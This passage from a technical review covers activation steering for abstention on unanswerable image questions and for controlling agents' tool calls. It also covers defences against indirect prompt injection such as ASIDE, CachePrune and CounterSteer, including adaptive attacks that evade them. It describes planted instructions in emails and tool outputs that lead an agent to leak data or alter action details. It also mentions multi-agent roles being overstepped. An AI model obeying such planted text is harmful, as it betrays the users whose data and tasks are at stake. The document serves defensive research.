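The threshold τ is halfway between the average values of u for answerable and unanswerable examples, and T is a quarter of the distance between those averages. A typical answerable question therefore gets σ(−2), or 12% of the edit, and a typical unanswerable one gets σ(2), or 88%. A layer processes all prompt positions together during prefill, so software can read the gate at the last position and scale the edit at every position in the same pass. The method adds about 1% to the running time.

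On UNK-VQA, a multiple-choice test with some unanswerable questions, steering raised correct refusals from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered correct answers from 37.5% to 31.5%. A written instruction to refuse when necessary made the model refuse far too often, with 93.8% correct refusals but only 6.1% correct answers. The harmonic mean of the two rates was 38.7 with steering, 11.5 with the instruction, and 35.2 with neither.

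A much simpler method almost matched it. When Hasanov and colleagues added a fixed 2 to the model's score for the "unanswerable" option, the harmonic mean was 38.0. Most of the gain on this test could therefore come from making the model more likely to refuse, without making it better at judging which questions can be answered from the image.

MM-UPD is a stricter test because it pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version, and the model has to handle both correctly. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model did both.

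| Why the question has no valid answer | No steering | Written instruction | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is missing | 24.6 | 37.7 | 30.2 |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 50.5 | 45.5 |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4 | 52.3 | 57.6 |

Steering did better than the instruction only when the question didn't fit the image, the case closest to misdescribing an image. When the correct option was missing, refusing whenever the model gave its own answer a low probability worked better than either, at 41.3%. Hasanov and colleagues think their features mainly detect a mismatch between parts of the prompt, whereas noticing a missing option requires checking the options one by one.

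Because each answer was a single letter, steering generated tokens would probably have added nothing in these tests. A text-only experiment with up to 1,024 generated tokens gives better evidence of how long an edit made during prefill can last. Over three sets of mathematics problems, steering Qwen3.5-2B raised correct refusals from 71.0% to 88.2% and lowered correct answers only from 71.3% to 69.2%. On questions that require combining several facts, the harmonic mean fell slightly, from 61.1 to 59.9. The researchers suggest that a model may not discover that such a question is unanswerable until it works through it, after the prefill edit has been made.

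### Selecting tokens to build a vector, then steering everywhere

A method can select tokens carefully when it builds a vector and still apply the vector everywhere. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, do this with pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Their starting point is the model's preference between the two:

f = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

They use integrated gradients to estimate how much each image or text token contributes to f. This method moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly f responds to each token along the way. They then blank out the 20 tokens that most favour the preferred answer and record how the activation at the last token changes. They do the same for the 20 that most favour the rejected answer. The steering vector is the first principal component of the changes for the preferred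 answer minus that for the rejected answer.

The method stops selecting tokens at this point. When the model answers a new question, the method adds the vector at every position and rescales each activation to its original length. It therefore can't show that steering the most influential tokens is better than steering the rest.

On MMHal-Bench, a set of open questions about images, hallucination rates fell from 62.4% to 51.4% in LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 52.3% to 47.3% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 46.8% to 44.2% in Gemma-3-12B. Steering everywhere did little damage to other abilities. Accuracy on MMMU, a broad test of questions with images, fell by 0.9 points in LLaVA and 0.5 in Qwen. An adaptation of CAA lowered Qwen's accuracy on the same test by 17 points, from 58.6% to 41.5%. Full-sequence steering therefore doesn't always cause the severe losses found in Bao and colleagues' arithmetic tests,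 and a better direction or the rescaling may prevent them.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared vectors built from image tokens alone, text tokens alone and both. In LLaVA, the rate at which the model favoured the preferred answer rose from 40.2% to 46.5% with image tokens, 44.3% with text tokens and 48.4% with both. Using both was also best in Qwen. The test concerned safe responses rather than accurate descriptions, and the researchers varied the tokens used to build the vector but steered every position each time.

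Liu, Ye and Zou published visual and textual intervention (VTI) in 2025. According to Gan and colleagues, it builds vectors from paired multimodal inputs and applies them to both visual and textual representations. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, VTI lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by 3.7 points in LLaVA, 2.4 in Qwen and 0.8 in Gemma, less than their own later method did. These totals don't show whether the visual or the textual edit reduced hallucinations more.

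VTI's results also weaken the argument against averaging over tokens. VTI, which the TLVS paper cites as an example of averaging, lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 27.0% in *Steer Where It Matters*. TLVS's untrained vector, built from selected tokens but applied at a fixed strength, lowered it only to 35.9%. The methods differ in other ways, but selecting tokens when building the vector can't by itself explain TLVS's success.

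### One-word answers and long captions

Three of these methods have results for both kinds of task in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The arrows run from the unsteered model to the steered one.

| Method | Steered positions | POPE accuracy (%) | Captions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTI | Visual and textual representations | 85.1 → 84.8 | 46.0 → 35.8 |
| TLVS | Generated tokens, by reliance on the image | 85.1 → 89.8 | 46.0 → 31.2 |
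| Signed steering | Last prompt token and all generated tokens | 85.2 → 86.6 | 57.6 → 35.8 |

The unsteered model's caption score differs by more than 11 points between the two studies used in this table. Caption length could explain much of the difference, because a longer caption gives a model more chances to mention something that isn't in the image. VTI and TLVS can be compared with each other, but not directly with signed steering.

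All three methods improved captions considerably, but their effects on yes-or-no questions ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 4.7 points. Good results on captions are therefore a poor predictor of how a method will do on short answers. The relevant positions also differ, because edits during decoding miss the first answer token. TLVS's gain on POPE may therefore come from an edit at the final prompt position, even though the method was designed for generated tokens.

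For one-word answers, the final prompt position and the question's words are reasonable places to start, and image tokens are an alternative to test at higher strengths. For captions, the evidence favours steering throughout generation, and TLVS supports concentrating it on words that depend on the image. But none of these studies tried a well-tuned prompt-only edit on captions, although such edits have changed long text-only answers. Extending Gan and colleagues' search to captions and generated tokens, with a wider range of strengths for the image tokens, would show whether captions need steering throughout.

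## Where in an agent's transcript can its tool calls be steered?

If a model's first generated token determines whether it calls a tool, one edit at the final prompt position can often start or stop the call. An edit there can also switch the call from one tool to another if their names begin differently. Attempts to control a call's arguments have failed so far. Most of this evidence comes from tests of single decisions. The two methods below that improve whole multi-step tasks steer throughout generation, and their developers did not test steering at fewer positions.

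When the invoice assistant calls its lookup tool, a few tokens determine most of what happens: the marker that opens the call, the first distinctive token of the tool's name, and the invoice number. The format fixes most of the other tokens, such as brackets and field names. A steering vector that would only make prose slightly clumsy can do more harm in a tool call, because a missing bracket or a misspelt tool name can stop the software from running the call.

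### What an edit leaves behind in the next turn

Suppose the developer edits the final prompt position at every turn to make lookups more likely. In the two turns of the invoice transcript, the edits fall at positions 340 and 444. The keys and values the model attends to as it writes its answer depend on whether the software kept the key-value cache.

| Positions | Cache kept | Cache rebuilt from the plain transcript |
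|---|---|---|
| 340 | Still edited | Unedited |
| 341–390, reasoning and tool call | Same words, with keys and values that the edit influenced | Same words, with new keys and values |
| 444 | Edited | Edited |

The same rule therefore leaves two edited positions in one case and one in the other, and by the thirtieth turn it leaves thirty and one. A steering strength that works well in single-turn tests could be too strong late in a long session if the edits accumulate.

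To reproduce the kept cache, the software must record which positions it edited and edit them again when it rebuilds the cache. A rule such as "steer only generated tokens" isn't enough, because positions 341–390 are part of the prompt by the second turn. If the software deletes the old reasoning before the second turn, it can keep the cache only up to position 340 and must process everything after that again. The edit at 340 stays in the cache, and the tool call's new keys and values depend on it.

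The layer also affects how much of an edit stays in the cache. An edit after the last layer never enters the cache, so it can affect the next turn only through the words it produced. An edit to the input of layer 24 in a 36-layer model, counting from zero, changes the keys and values stored in the last twelve layers. These stored changes influenced later choices in Berg and Kaiser's experiments but had little effect in Vitenko's. The tool-use studies below don't seem to have compared keeping the cache with rebuilding it, so we don't know how much the stored changes matter for agents.

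### Whether the model calls a tool

Some models open every tool call with a special marker, which makes the decision to call a tool easy to study. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this decision mainly in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, so that the marker, if generated, was the first token of the output. They built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb. The model called a file-writing tool when the verb was "write" or "save" and answered in text when it was "discuss" or "explore". They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect.

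To locate the decision to open a call, they copied the activation at one position of a "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt and checked whether the model now opened one. The position where this worked shifted from the verb in lower layers to the final prompt position in higher layers. At layer 24, copying at the final position produced a call every time. The best position to edit therefore depends on the layer, as in the *MicroLens* task about cities and state capitals.

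The tool-call vector is the average difference in activations between "write" and "discuss" prompts, measured at layer 24 and the final prompt position over 300 pairs. Gong and colleagues applied it once, at that position. On the other 200 pairs, adding it raised the calling rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. They also built separate vectors for neighbouring layers. At layer 22, adding that layer's vector produced calls on 82% of "discuss" prompts, but subtracting it still left calls on 46% of "write" prompts.

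Gong and colleagues found that this vector mostly represents the absence of a reason not to call the tool, rather than a wish to use it. The system prompt already makes calls likely. With neutral verbs such as "handle", the average probability of a call was 0.85, and with "discuss" and similar verbs it was 0.004. This tendency came mostly from the template that shows how to format a call. With only that template in the system prompt, the probability was above 0.99 for both kinds of verb, and without the template it was almost zero.

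Verbs like "discuss" suppress the tendency to call a tool by activating features associated with not needing to act. When the researchers switched off five of these features at the final prompt position, the calling rate on "discuss" prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, compared with 2.5% when they switched off randomly chosen suppressing features. The five features account for only about 9% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt along the vector. How a verb affects the calling rate also depends on the tool. "Review" led to a call in 4% of prompts when the tool wrote files and in 100% when it submitted reviews.

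The vector also worked well outside coding prompts. Gong and colleagues took partly completed conversations from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service with many tools, and edited the final prompt position before the next decision. For Qwen3-8B, these conversations were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long. Each model had its own vector, and the table gives the percentage of decisions that changed.

| Model | Calls stopped | Calls stopped by a random vector | Calls started |
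|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3 | 0.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7 | 1.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0 | 8.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3 | 17.3 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0 | 0.5 | 92.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5 | 2.0 | 45.0 |

Random vectors of the same length never started a call. To start one, the model has to produce a particular token, and almost any disturbance might prevent that. In a separate test on requests with no explicit action verb, random vectors at 1.5 times the usual length stopped up to 74% of calls. A high stopping rate is therefore weak evidence that a steering vector has a specific effect unless random vectors are tested too.

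The researchers scored only the next token, even though the conversations have many turns. They did not check whether the resulting calls named a suitable tool, contained valid arguments or helped finish the task, so their results show almost nothing about the edit's side effects.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, measured some of these side effects. They ranked questions by how likely the model was to open a call, then made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for the least likely questions from the average for the most likely. They read the activations at the last prompt token but added the vector at every position. They gave Qwen3-4B a search engine, a calculator and Python. It called a tool on 7% of questions without steering and on 82% at a strength of 2. At that strength, its calls still mostly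 went to the appropriate tool, with 100% of those on obscure facts going to search, 99% of those on arithmetic to the calculator, and 90% of those on strings and dates to Python.

When the search tool was live, accuracy on questions about obscure facts rose from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. The tasks were short, often a single search followed by an answer. The questions also came from the least-viewed tenth of the dataset, where searching more often is nearly always a good idea.

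Strong steering damaged the tool calls. At a strength of 3, Qwen3-4B began to produce malformed calls in one of three single-tool tests. At high strengths, Gemma 4 E4B and gpt-oss-20b invented tool names. Because Chen and colleagues added the vector at every position, it also acted on the tokens of the tool name and arguments, which come after the decision to call. Steering only the final prompt position might avoid some of this damage, but they did not compare positions.

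### When the model reasons first

The final prompt position is less useful if the model reasons before it acts. In the invoice transcript, thirty tokens of reasoning separate position 340 from the tool call, and the model could easily make its decision during that reasoning. Chen and colleagues had to bypass the reasoning of such models before they could read the decision.

Another option is to steer the generated token just before the action. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that begin every turn with a heading made of three hash marks and a word such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". When the model produces the hash marks, software repeats that decoding step with a vector added at their position, before the model chooses the word. The vector is the average activation at the hash marks of reasoning headings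 minus the average at the hash marks of tool headings, so adding it discourages tool use.

The researchers tested this in complete loops of reasoning and tool use. The table gives the average number of tool calls per question and the percentage of correct answers, first for the unsteered agent and then for the steered one. "Time" questions need up-to-date information.

| Model | Maths: calls | Maths: accuracy | Time: calls | Time: accuracy |
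|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3 → 11.8 | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0 → 48.3 | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56 → 45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0 → 43.5 | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59 → 47 |
| Mistral-Small | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0 → 65.4 | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62 → 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5 → 63.2 | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63 → 49 |

Editing one token per turn removed most of the tool calls in mathematics, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The missing searches can't explain all of the larger losses on time questions, although Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to them. Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points without making fewer calls, and Llama-3.1-70B lost 14 although its calls fell by less than a tenth. Removing the vector's direction at the hash marks encourages tool use, but it did similar harm. Llama-3.1-8B made 3.87 calls per time question, and its accuracy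 fell to 44%. Some of the loss probably comes from disturbing the activation at that position, whether the edit encourages or discourages tool use. Adding a random vector of the same length at the hash marks would test this.

### Which tool it calls, and with what arguments

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered the choice between tools at the last prompt token. The prompt already contained the start of the call, so the next token began the tool's name. For each tool, they averaged the activation at this position over two or three requests, then subtracted one tool's average from another's. They added the difference once, after the last layer in their main tests. With 15 invented tools, steering produced the chosen name in 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Random vectors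 of the same length switched the tool in at most three pairs.

An edit after the last layer can change only the next token. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", such as get_weather and get_news, and in these runs the model always completed "get" with the same name for a given request. So this edit can't switch the call from one of these four to another, which rules out 12 of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. It can switch a call from each of the other 11 tools to at most one of the four, which rules out another 33. Of the remaining 165 pairs, steering succeeded on 161 to 163 in the best models.

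Steering can separate tools whose names begin the same way if it is applied where the names diverge. Wu and colleagues wrote the shared beginning into the prompt and steered its last token, which let them switch between the tools. Directly raising the score of the desired next token at that point could do the same. Steering a middle layer at the original position can also work, because that edit stays in the cache. At a high strength, this separated the "get" tools in 24 of 36 trials in Gemma 3 4B, but in none in Qwen 3 4B and two in Llama 3.1 8B.

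Steering was less reliable in more realistic settings. With 150 tools, three models wrote the chosen tool's exact name in only 20–25% of pairs. The rate was 31–43% for individual calls in stored customer-service conversations. Wu and colleagues did not steer agents during live tasks, and they scored only whether the model wrote the chosen name, not whether the call made sense.

The model seems to choose arguments to fit the tool name. After steering switched the tool, some models filled in arguments that suited the new one, but they did much the same when the researchers supplied the new name without steering. Steering failed to change the value of an argument or the output format. A call needs exact details, such as the number 118 in the invoice task, and the model usually has to copy these from its context. A vector that captures the average difference between requests for two tools is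 unlikely to contain them. Steering nearer the argument might work better, but these tests didn't include that.

### Steering throughout a multi-step task

Steering can improve an agent's decision about whether to call a tool without making the rest of the interaction more successful. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents correctly chose to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline, and whether the interaction then succeeded. In Qwen3-8B, a steering vector found with principal component analysis scored 42.0% on the decision, against 40.5% for a written instruction, but only 16.25% on follow-up success, against 24.5%. Written instructions also had higher follow-up success than every steering method tested, in all three models. High calling rates like those in Gong and colleagues' tests are therefore weak evidence that an agent will finish more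 tasks.

Two methods do report better results on whole tasks. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan et al., 2026) turns an agent's past attempts into steering vectors. For some tasks, it contrasts the activation at the end of successful attempts with that at the end of failures. For others, it contrasts useful steps with repeated or invalid ones from the same failed attempt. Given a new task, it retrieves the eight most similar past tasks and computes a vector from their contrasts.

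It adds this vector to the current token at every generation step, in layers 17–19 of Qwen3 and 46–48 of MiniCPM3. It uses the highest strength that keeps the change in next-token probabilities below a limit. The agents worked on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
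|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| One fixed vector (CAA) | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Neural Procedural Memory | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written workflows | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Neural Procedural Memory and workflows | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

Combining steering with written steps did best, which suggests that steering helps beyond what the written steps provide. However, about three-quarters of the gain from steering alone in Qwen3-8B came from household tasks, where success rose from 39.6% to 56.7%. The other three scores rose by 1 to 2.5 points. CAA's poor results show that steering at every step can sharply lower scores. In Qwen3-8B, it cut the shopping score from 46.3 to 20.7.

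Zhao and colleagues did not compare token positions, so a single edit at the start of each turn might have worked as well. In Yap's agent experiment, steering only during decoding had almost no effect on the number of tool calls. The methods may differ less than they seem. Zhao and colleagues' "current token" at the first step is presumably the final prompt position, and their agents could write out a thought before acting, so steering during generation had time to change the action. Zhao and colleagues also did not score format or arguments separately. A count of invalid actions before and after steering would have been especially informative, because such actions were among the failures used to build some of the vectors.

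The other method aims to keep agents in a group to their own jobs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, worked with ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents with roles such as chief executive and code reviewer build software together. A reviewer that rewrites the code instead of commenting on it is overstepping its role. The role vector is the average difference at the last token between prompts with and without the role's instructions. At every decoding step, software edits the latest token:

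h ← h + α · p · v

Here p is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the agent is overstepping. With Qwen2.5-7B, α was 1.2, so a token with p = 0.1 received 0.12 times the vector and one with p = 0.9 received 1.08 times. The edits acted at layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The table shows results for ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 software tasks. Quality ranges from 0 to 1 and averages how complete the program is, whether it runs, and how closely it matches the request.

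| Method | Tasks with overstepping (%) | Quality | Time per task (s) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.7 | 0.755 | 341 | 37,700 |
| Fine-tuning for each role | 11.5 | 0.830 | 228 | 26,100 |
| Constant steering | 5.9 | 0.821 | 207 | 22,800 |
| On or off, by the classifier | 9.8 | 0.822 | 237 | 27,600 |
| Scaled by the classifier | 7.8 | 0.838 | 211 | 24,300 |

Constant steering prevented the most overstepping but occasionally produced meaningless text when an agent was already doing its job. Scaling the edit allowed slightly more overstepping but produced better software. Across both systems and both models, scaled steering improved quality by 10–11% and finished tasks 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast.

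The benefit probably spreads between agents through the text. Agents with different prompts can't simply share a key-value cache, but each one reads what the others wrote, so a reviewer that stays in its role leaves less unwanted code in the next agent's context. Yang and colleagues varied the steering strength and layer but not the token positions, and they did not measure the format or arguments of tool calls. The nearest evidence on tool calls is the share of finished programs that ran, which rose from 87.1% to 95.5% with scaled steering.

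## Can edits to tool-output tokens stop an agent from obeying instructions in them?

In tests on text, edits to tool-output tokens can stop most attacks. The method tested most thoroughly on agents subtracts a vector at every tool-output position. Across five models on a standard benchmark, it prevented 50–97% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and the models kept 93–100% of their performance on ordinary tasks. It is less reliable when the planted text changes only a detail of an action the user wanted, and it doesn't help when the user has told the agent to follow whatever a document says.

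In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, webpage or file that a model later retrieves while doing a task for someone else. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks Gemini to summarise unread emails, one of the emails contains the attacker's instructions, and Gemini forwards the user's private messages to the attacker. This can happen because current models don't perfectly distinguish instructions they should trust from data they should only process.

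Token positions offer a way to make that distinction. In the invoice transcript, planted instructions could only be at positions 391–440, which hold the record that the lookup tool returned. The software can't easily detect whether the record is malicious, but it inserted the record, so it can set m(t) to 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. This edit can't alter the user's request, which comes earlier. Steering the decision to call a tool would be a much less selective defence, since it would also suppress calls the user wants.

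### Marking untrusted tokens before the first layer

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks untrusted text as it enters the model by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. An embedding is the vector a token has before any layer processes it. The method replaces each pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) in the embedding with (−x₂, x₁). The new vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it, so the word "send" in an email starts from a different vector than "send" in the user's request.

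An ordinary model has not been trained on rotated embeddings, so ASIDE requires fine-tuning. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they gave the same training to models without the rotation, whose inputs had special tokens around the data and a written explanation of which part was instructions and which was data.

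A model gets a high separation score if it carries out an unrelated instruction placed in the instruction part of a prompt but ignores the same instruction in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points. The next table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and with the rotation. BIPIA hides instructions in material such as emails, webpages and code, and Structured Queries adds them to the data that accompanies a request. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness as the percentage of answers that a judge prefers to those of an older GPT-3.5 model.

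| Model | BIPIA, text | BIPIA, code | Structured Queries, out-of-domain | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0 → 4.8 | 17.9 → 15.1 | 45.3 → 50.2 | 80.3 → 78.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8 → 3.0 | 14.8 → 17.3 | 54.6 → 51.2 | 81.3 → 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 → 4.1 | 22.8 → 9.2 | 50.5 → 47.3 | 89.3 → 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3 → 14.5 | 17.1 → 6.2 | 50.2 → 49.0 | 85.3 → 83.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2 → 2.8 | 5.9 → 1.4 | 45.3 → 7.6 | 76.3 → 76.1 |
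| Mistral 7B | 11.1 → 0.5 | 13.7 → 3.2 | 24.3 → 10.8 | 44.3 → 45.4 |

ASIDE made attacks hidden in text less successful in every model. On Structured Queries, the average attack success rate fell from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3 and Mistral. Helpfulness barely changed on AlpacaEval. However, on a separate measure of how often models carry out legitimate instructions, Mistral fell from 45.0% to 25.3% and Llama 3.1 from 70.3% to 63.0%.

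The rotation itself seems to provide the protection. When Zverev and colleagues gave the planted instruction ordinary embeddings and left everything else rotated, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. An earlier method, ISE, adds one learned vector to the embedding of every data token, much like a steering vector at the input, and it gave little or no protection on average. A classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data in the first layers of a model using ISE, but in later layers its accuracy fell to about the level of an ordinary model. With ASIDE, instructions and data remained easier to tell apart in later layers.

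Another defence acts earlier, when software turns a tool's output into tokens. Outside text can imitate the control tokens that mark a new speaker's turn. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues encoded these imitations as ordinary pieces of words, which leaves the visible text unchanged. This lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points in three of four model families, but by only 8 points in Qwen3-8B, which could still recognise the imitation by reasoning about the text. The standard setting covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. It missed the tokens that mark tool output in 33 of the 67 configurations they examined, so developers need to check their own configurations.

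### Editing activations in a finished model

Other defences leave the model's weights unchanged. *CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) edits the key-value cache. It uses attribution to estimate which parts of the cached context lead the model to treat that context as instructions, then prunes those parts so that later tokens can't attend to them.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested CachePrune on agents, using a new implementation because no public one existed. In gpt-oss-20b, CachePrune lowered the share of successful attacks from 48.3% to 21.6% and kept 88.7% of performance on ordinary tasks. CachePrune computes its attribution at the first response token, but that token gave no signal in the test. Obedient and disobedient responses first diverged 4 to 36 tokens into the reasoning, so for reasoning models the attribution has to use a later token.

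CounterSteer, Russinovich's own method, is closer to ordinary steering. For each model, it compares episodes that differ only in whether the model follows a planted instruction. The steering direction d is the average activation over the planted text when the model obeys it, minus the average when the model resists. During prefill, software then edits every tool-output position at three layers:

h ← ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

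Here σ is the typical spread of activations along d, and α sets the strength. The edit turns each activation but keeps its length.

Before using a direction, Russinovich checked that adding it had the opposite effect from subtracting it. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%, while adding random directions of the same size never did. This makes it unlikely that CounterSteer works only by disturbing the text until the model can't read it.

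The software never edits generated tokens or the user's request. It can also repeat the same edits whenever it rebuilds the cache, because the rule depends only on which tokens came from a tool.

The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings. Russinovich used 180 combinations of a user task and an attack. The last column gives performance without attacks, as a percentage of the undefended model's.

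| Model | Successful attacks (%), undefended | Successful attacks (%), CounterSteer | Ordinary performance kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

The Llama result is weak evidence, since that model completed only about a quarter of the tasks even without attacks. How much performance a model loses also depends on the tasks. GLM-4.5-Air lost none on AgentDojo but kept only 78.8% of its ordinary performance on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

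### Reading the activations instead

A developer can also use a model's internal signals to find planted instructions and remove the text. In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each outside document, followed by the fixed reply "Sure." They record the activation at the last token and the gradients of the attention layers, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. A small classifier trained on 200 documents uses both to detect whether the document contains an instruction.

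The classifier was 99.6% accurate on documents like those in its training data and 96.9% accurate on news articles with a different set of instructions. Using the activation alone lowered accuracy on the news articles only slightly, to 96.2%. Removing the flagged documents reduced the success rate of BIPIA attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo from 33.6% to 0.12%. Reading activations has an advantage over editing them here, because one model can screen documents for another whose activations aren't public, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

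An accuracy of 96.9% may be too low for routine use. If the detector makes errors equally often on clean documents and documents with planted instructions, and one document in 1,000 contains an attack, it would remove about 31 harmless documents for each attack. When the detector removes a document, the agent also loses every fact in it. And since the detector learned to recognise instructions in general, it may well flag a recipe or an installation guide. The clean documents in these tests were encyclopedia and news articles, which contain few instructions.

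Russinovich's comparison on gpt-oss-20b shows how much this loss can affect an agent. The two filters are separate classifiers that take the text itself as input. These figures come from a different run than those in the previous table, so CounterSteer's results differ slightly.

| Defence | Successful attacks (%) | Task success under attack (%) | Ordinary performance kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
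| None | 48.3 | 55.1 | – |
| CounterSteer | 9.1 | 71.6 | 90.6 |
| CachePrune | 21.6 | 68.8 | 88.7 |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 20.5 | 31.1 | 100.0 |
| PIGuard filter | 1.1 | 10.6 | 58.2 |

PIGuard stopped nearly every attack but made the agent much less useful. PromptGuard-2 did not reduce the agent's performance on ordinary tasks, but under attack it deleted messages that also contained information the agent needed. The two methods that edit activations let the agent finish many more tasks.

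The figures for task success under attack, however, understate how well all the defences preserve useful information. *Indirect Prompt Injections: Are Firewalls All You Need, or Stronger Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite facts the task requires. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents, so the agent could not complete the task under any defence.

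Some methods try to keep agents more useful by removing less text. In *Attention Is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues use attention patterns to locate the planted tokens and remove only those. In *Causal Armor*, Kim, Wallis and colleagues (2026) intervene only when a piece of untrusted text contributes more to a sensitive action than the user's request does. They argue that cleaning every input slows agents down and makes them less useful even when there is no attack.

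A direction that detects attacks well may not help stop them. Russinovich found a direction that cleanly separated successful from unsuccessful attacks, but steering along it barely changed the attack success rate, which was 29.9% with steering and 30.3% without. The direction probably represented the result of the model's decision rather than its cause.

### Attackers who adapt

All the results so far come from fixed sets of attacks. Shi and colleagues found that many defences did well on such sets but failed after small changes to the attack. They therefore argue that testers should adapt their attacks to each defence, as a real attacker would. They also found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, so making models more capable in general won't necessarily solve the problem.

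ASIDE and the detector were tested only on fixed attacks, and ASIDE only in single exchanges, so we don't know how well either would work against an attacker who had studied it. CounterSteer has been tested against much harder attacks, including those from AutoDojo, a program that revises each attack over six rounds according to how the defended agent responds. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% of the time with CounterSteer. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73.0% and 18.8%. CounterSteer cut the success rate by about three-quarters, but AutoDojo's attacks still got past it more than twice as often as the fixed set did. The PromptGuard-2 filter gave almost no protection against AutoDojo.

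Keeping the steering vector secret doesn't seem essential. When Russinovich gave a simulated attacker the exact vector and strength, 2 of 52 attacks succeeded. CounterSteer also stopped all 2,052 attacks replayed from a public competition, 128 of which worked on the undefended model. However, those attacks weren't written to get past CounterSteer, and Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air had no adaptive tests. AutoDojo might also do better with more than six rounds.

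The adaptive tests did expose a serious weakness against planted text that changes a detail of the right action instead of calling for a new one. Such text might make the invoice assistant do its usual lookup with the wrong invoice number. CounterSteer cut the success rate of fixed attacks of this kind in webpages by 86% in gpt-oss-20b. But when Russinovich searched for wordings that would get past it, the search succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 3 of 18 for attacks that called for a new action.

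These attacks may escape CounterSteer because the model adopts the false detail while writing its response, after it has processed the tool output. Classifiers applied to the planted text's activations could hardly predict whether an attack would succeed (they scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance), but they scored 0.82 to 0.90 at the position where the model wrote the altered detail. Between those two positions, the model had usually quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it, typically about 1,300 characters into its response. By then the false detail was in generated tokens, which CounterSteer doesn't edit.

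Steering those generated tokens as well didn't solve the problem. With edits at every decoding step, 4 of 65 fixed attacks succeeded instead of 5, and the adaptive search still succeeded in 11 of 18 cases. Vectors have also failed when developers tried to use them to change a tool call's arguments, so a single fixed direction may be poorly suited to controlling such details.

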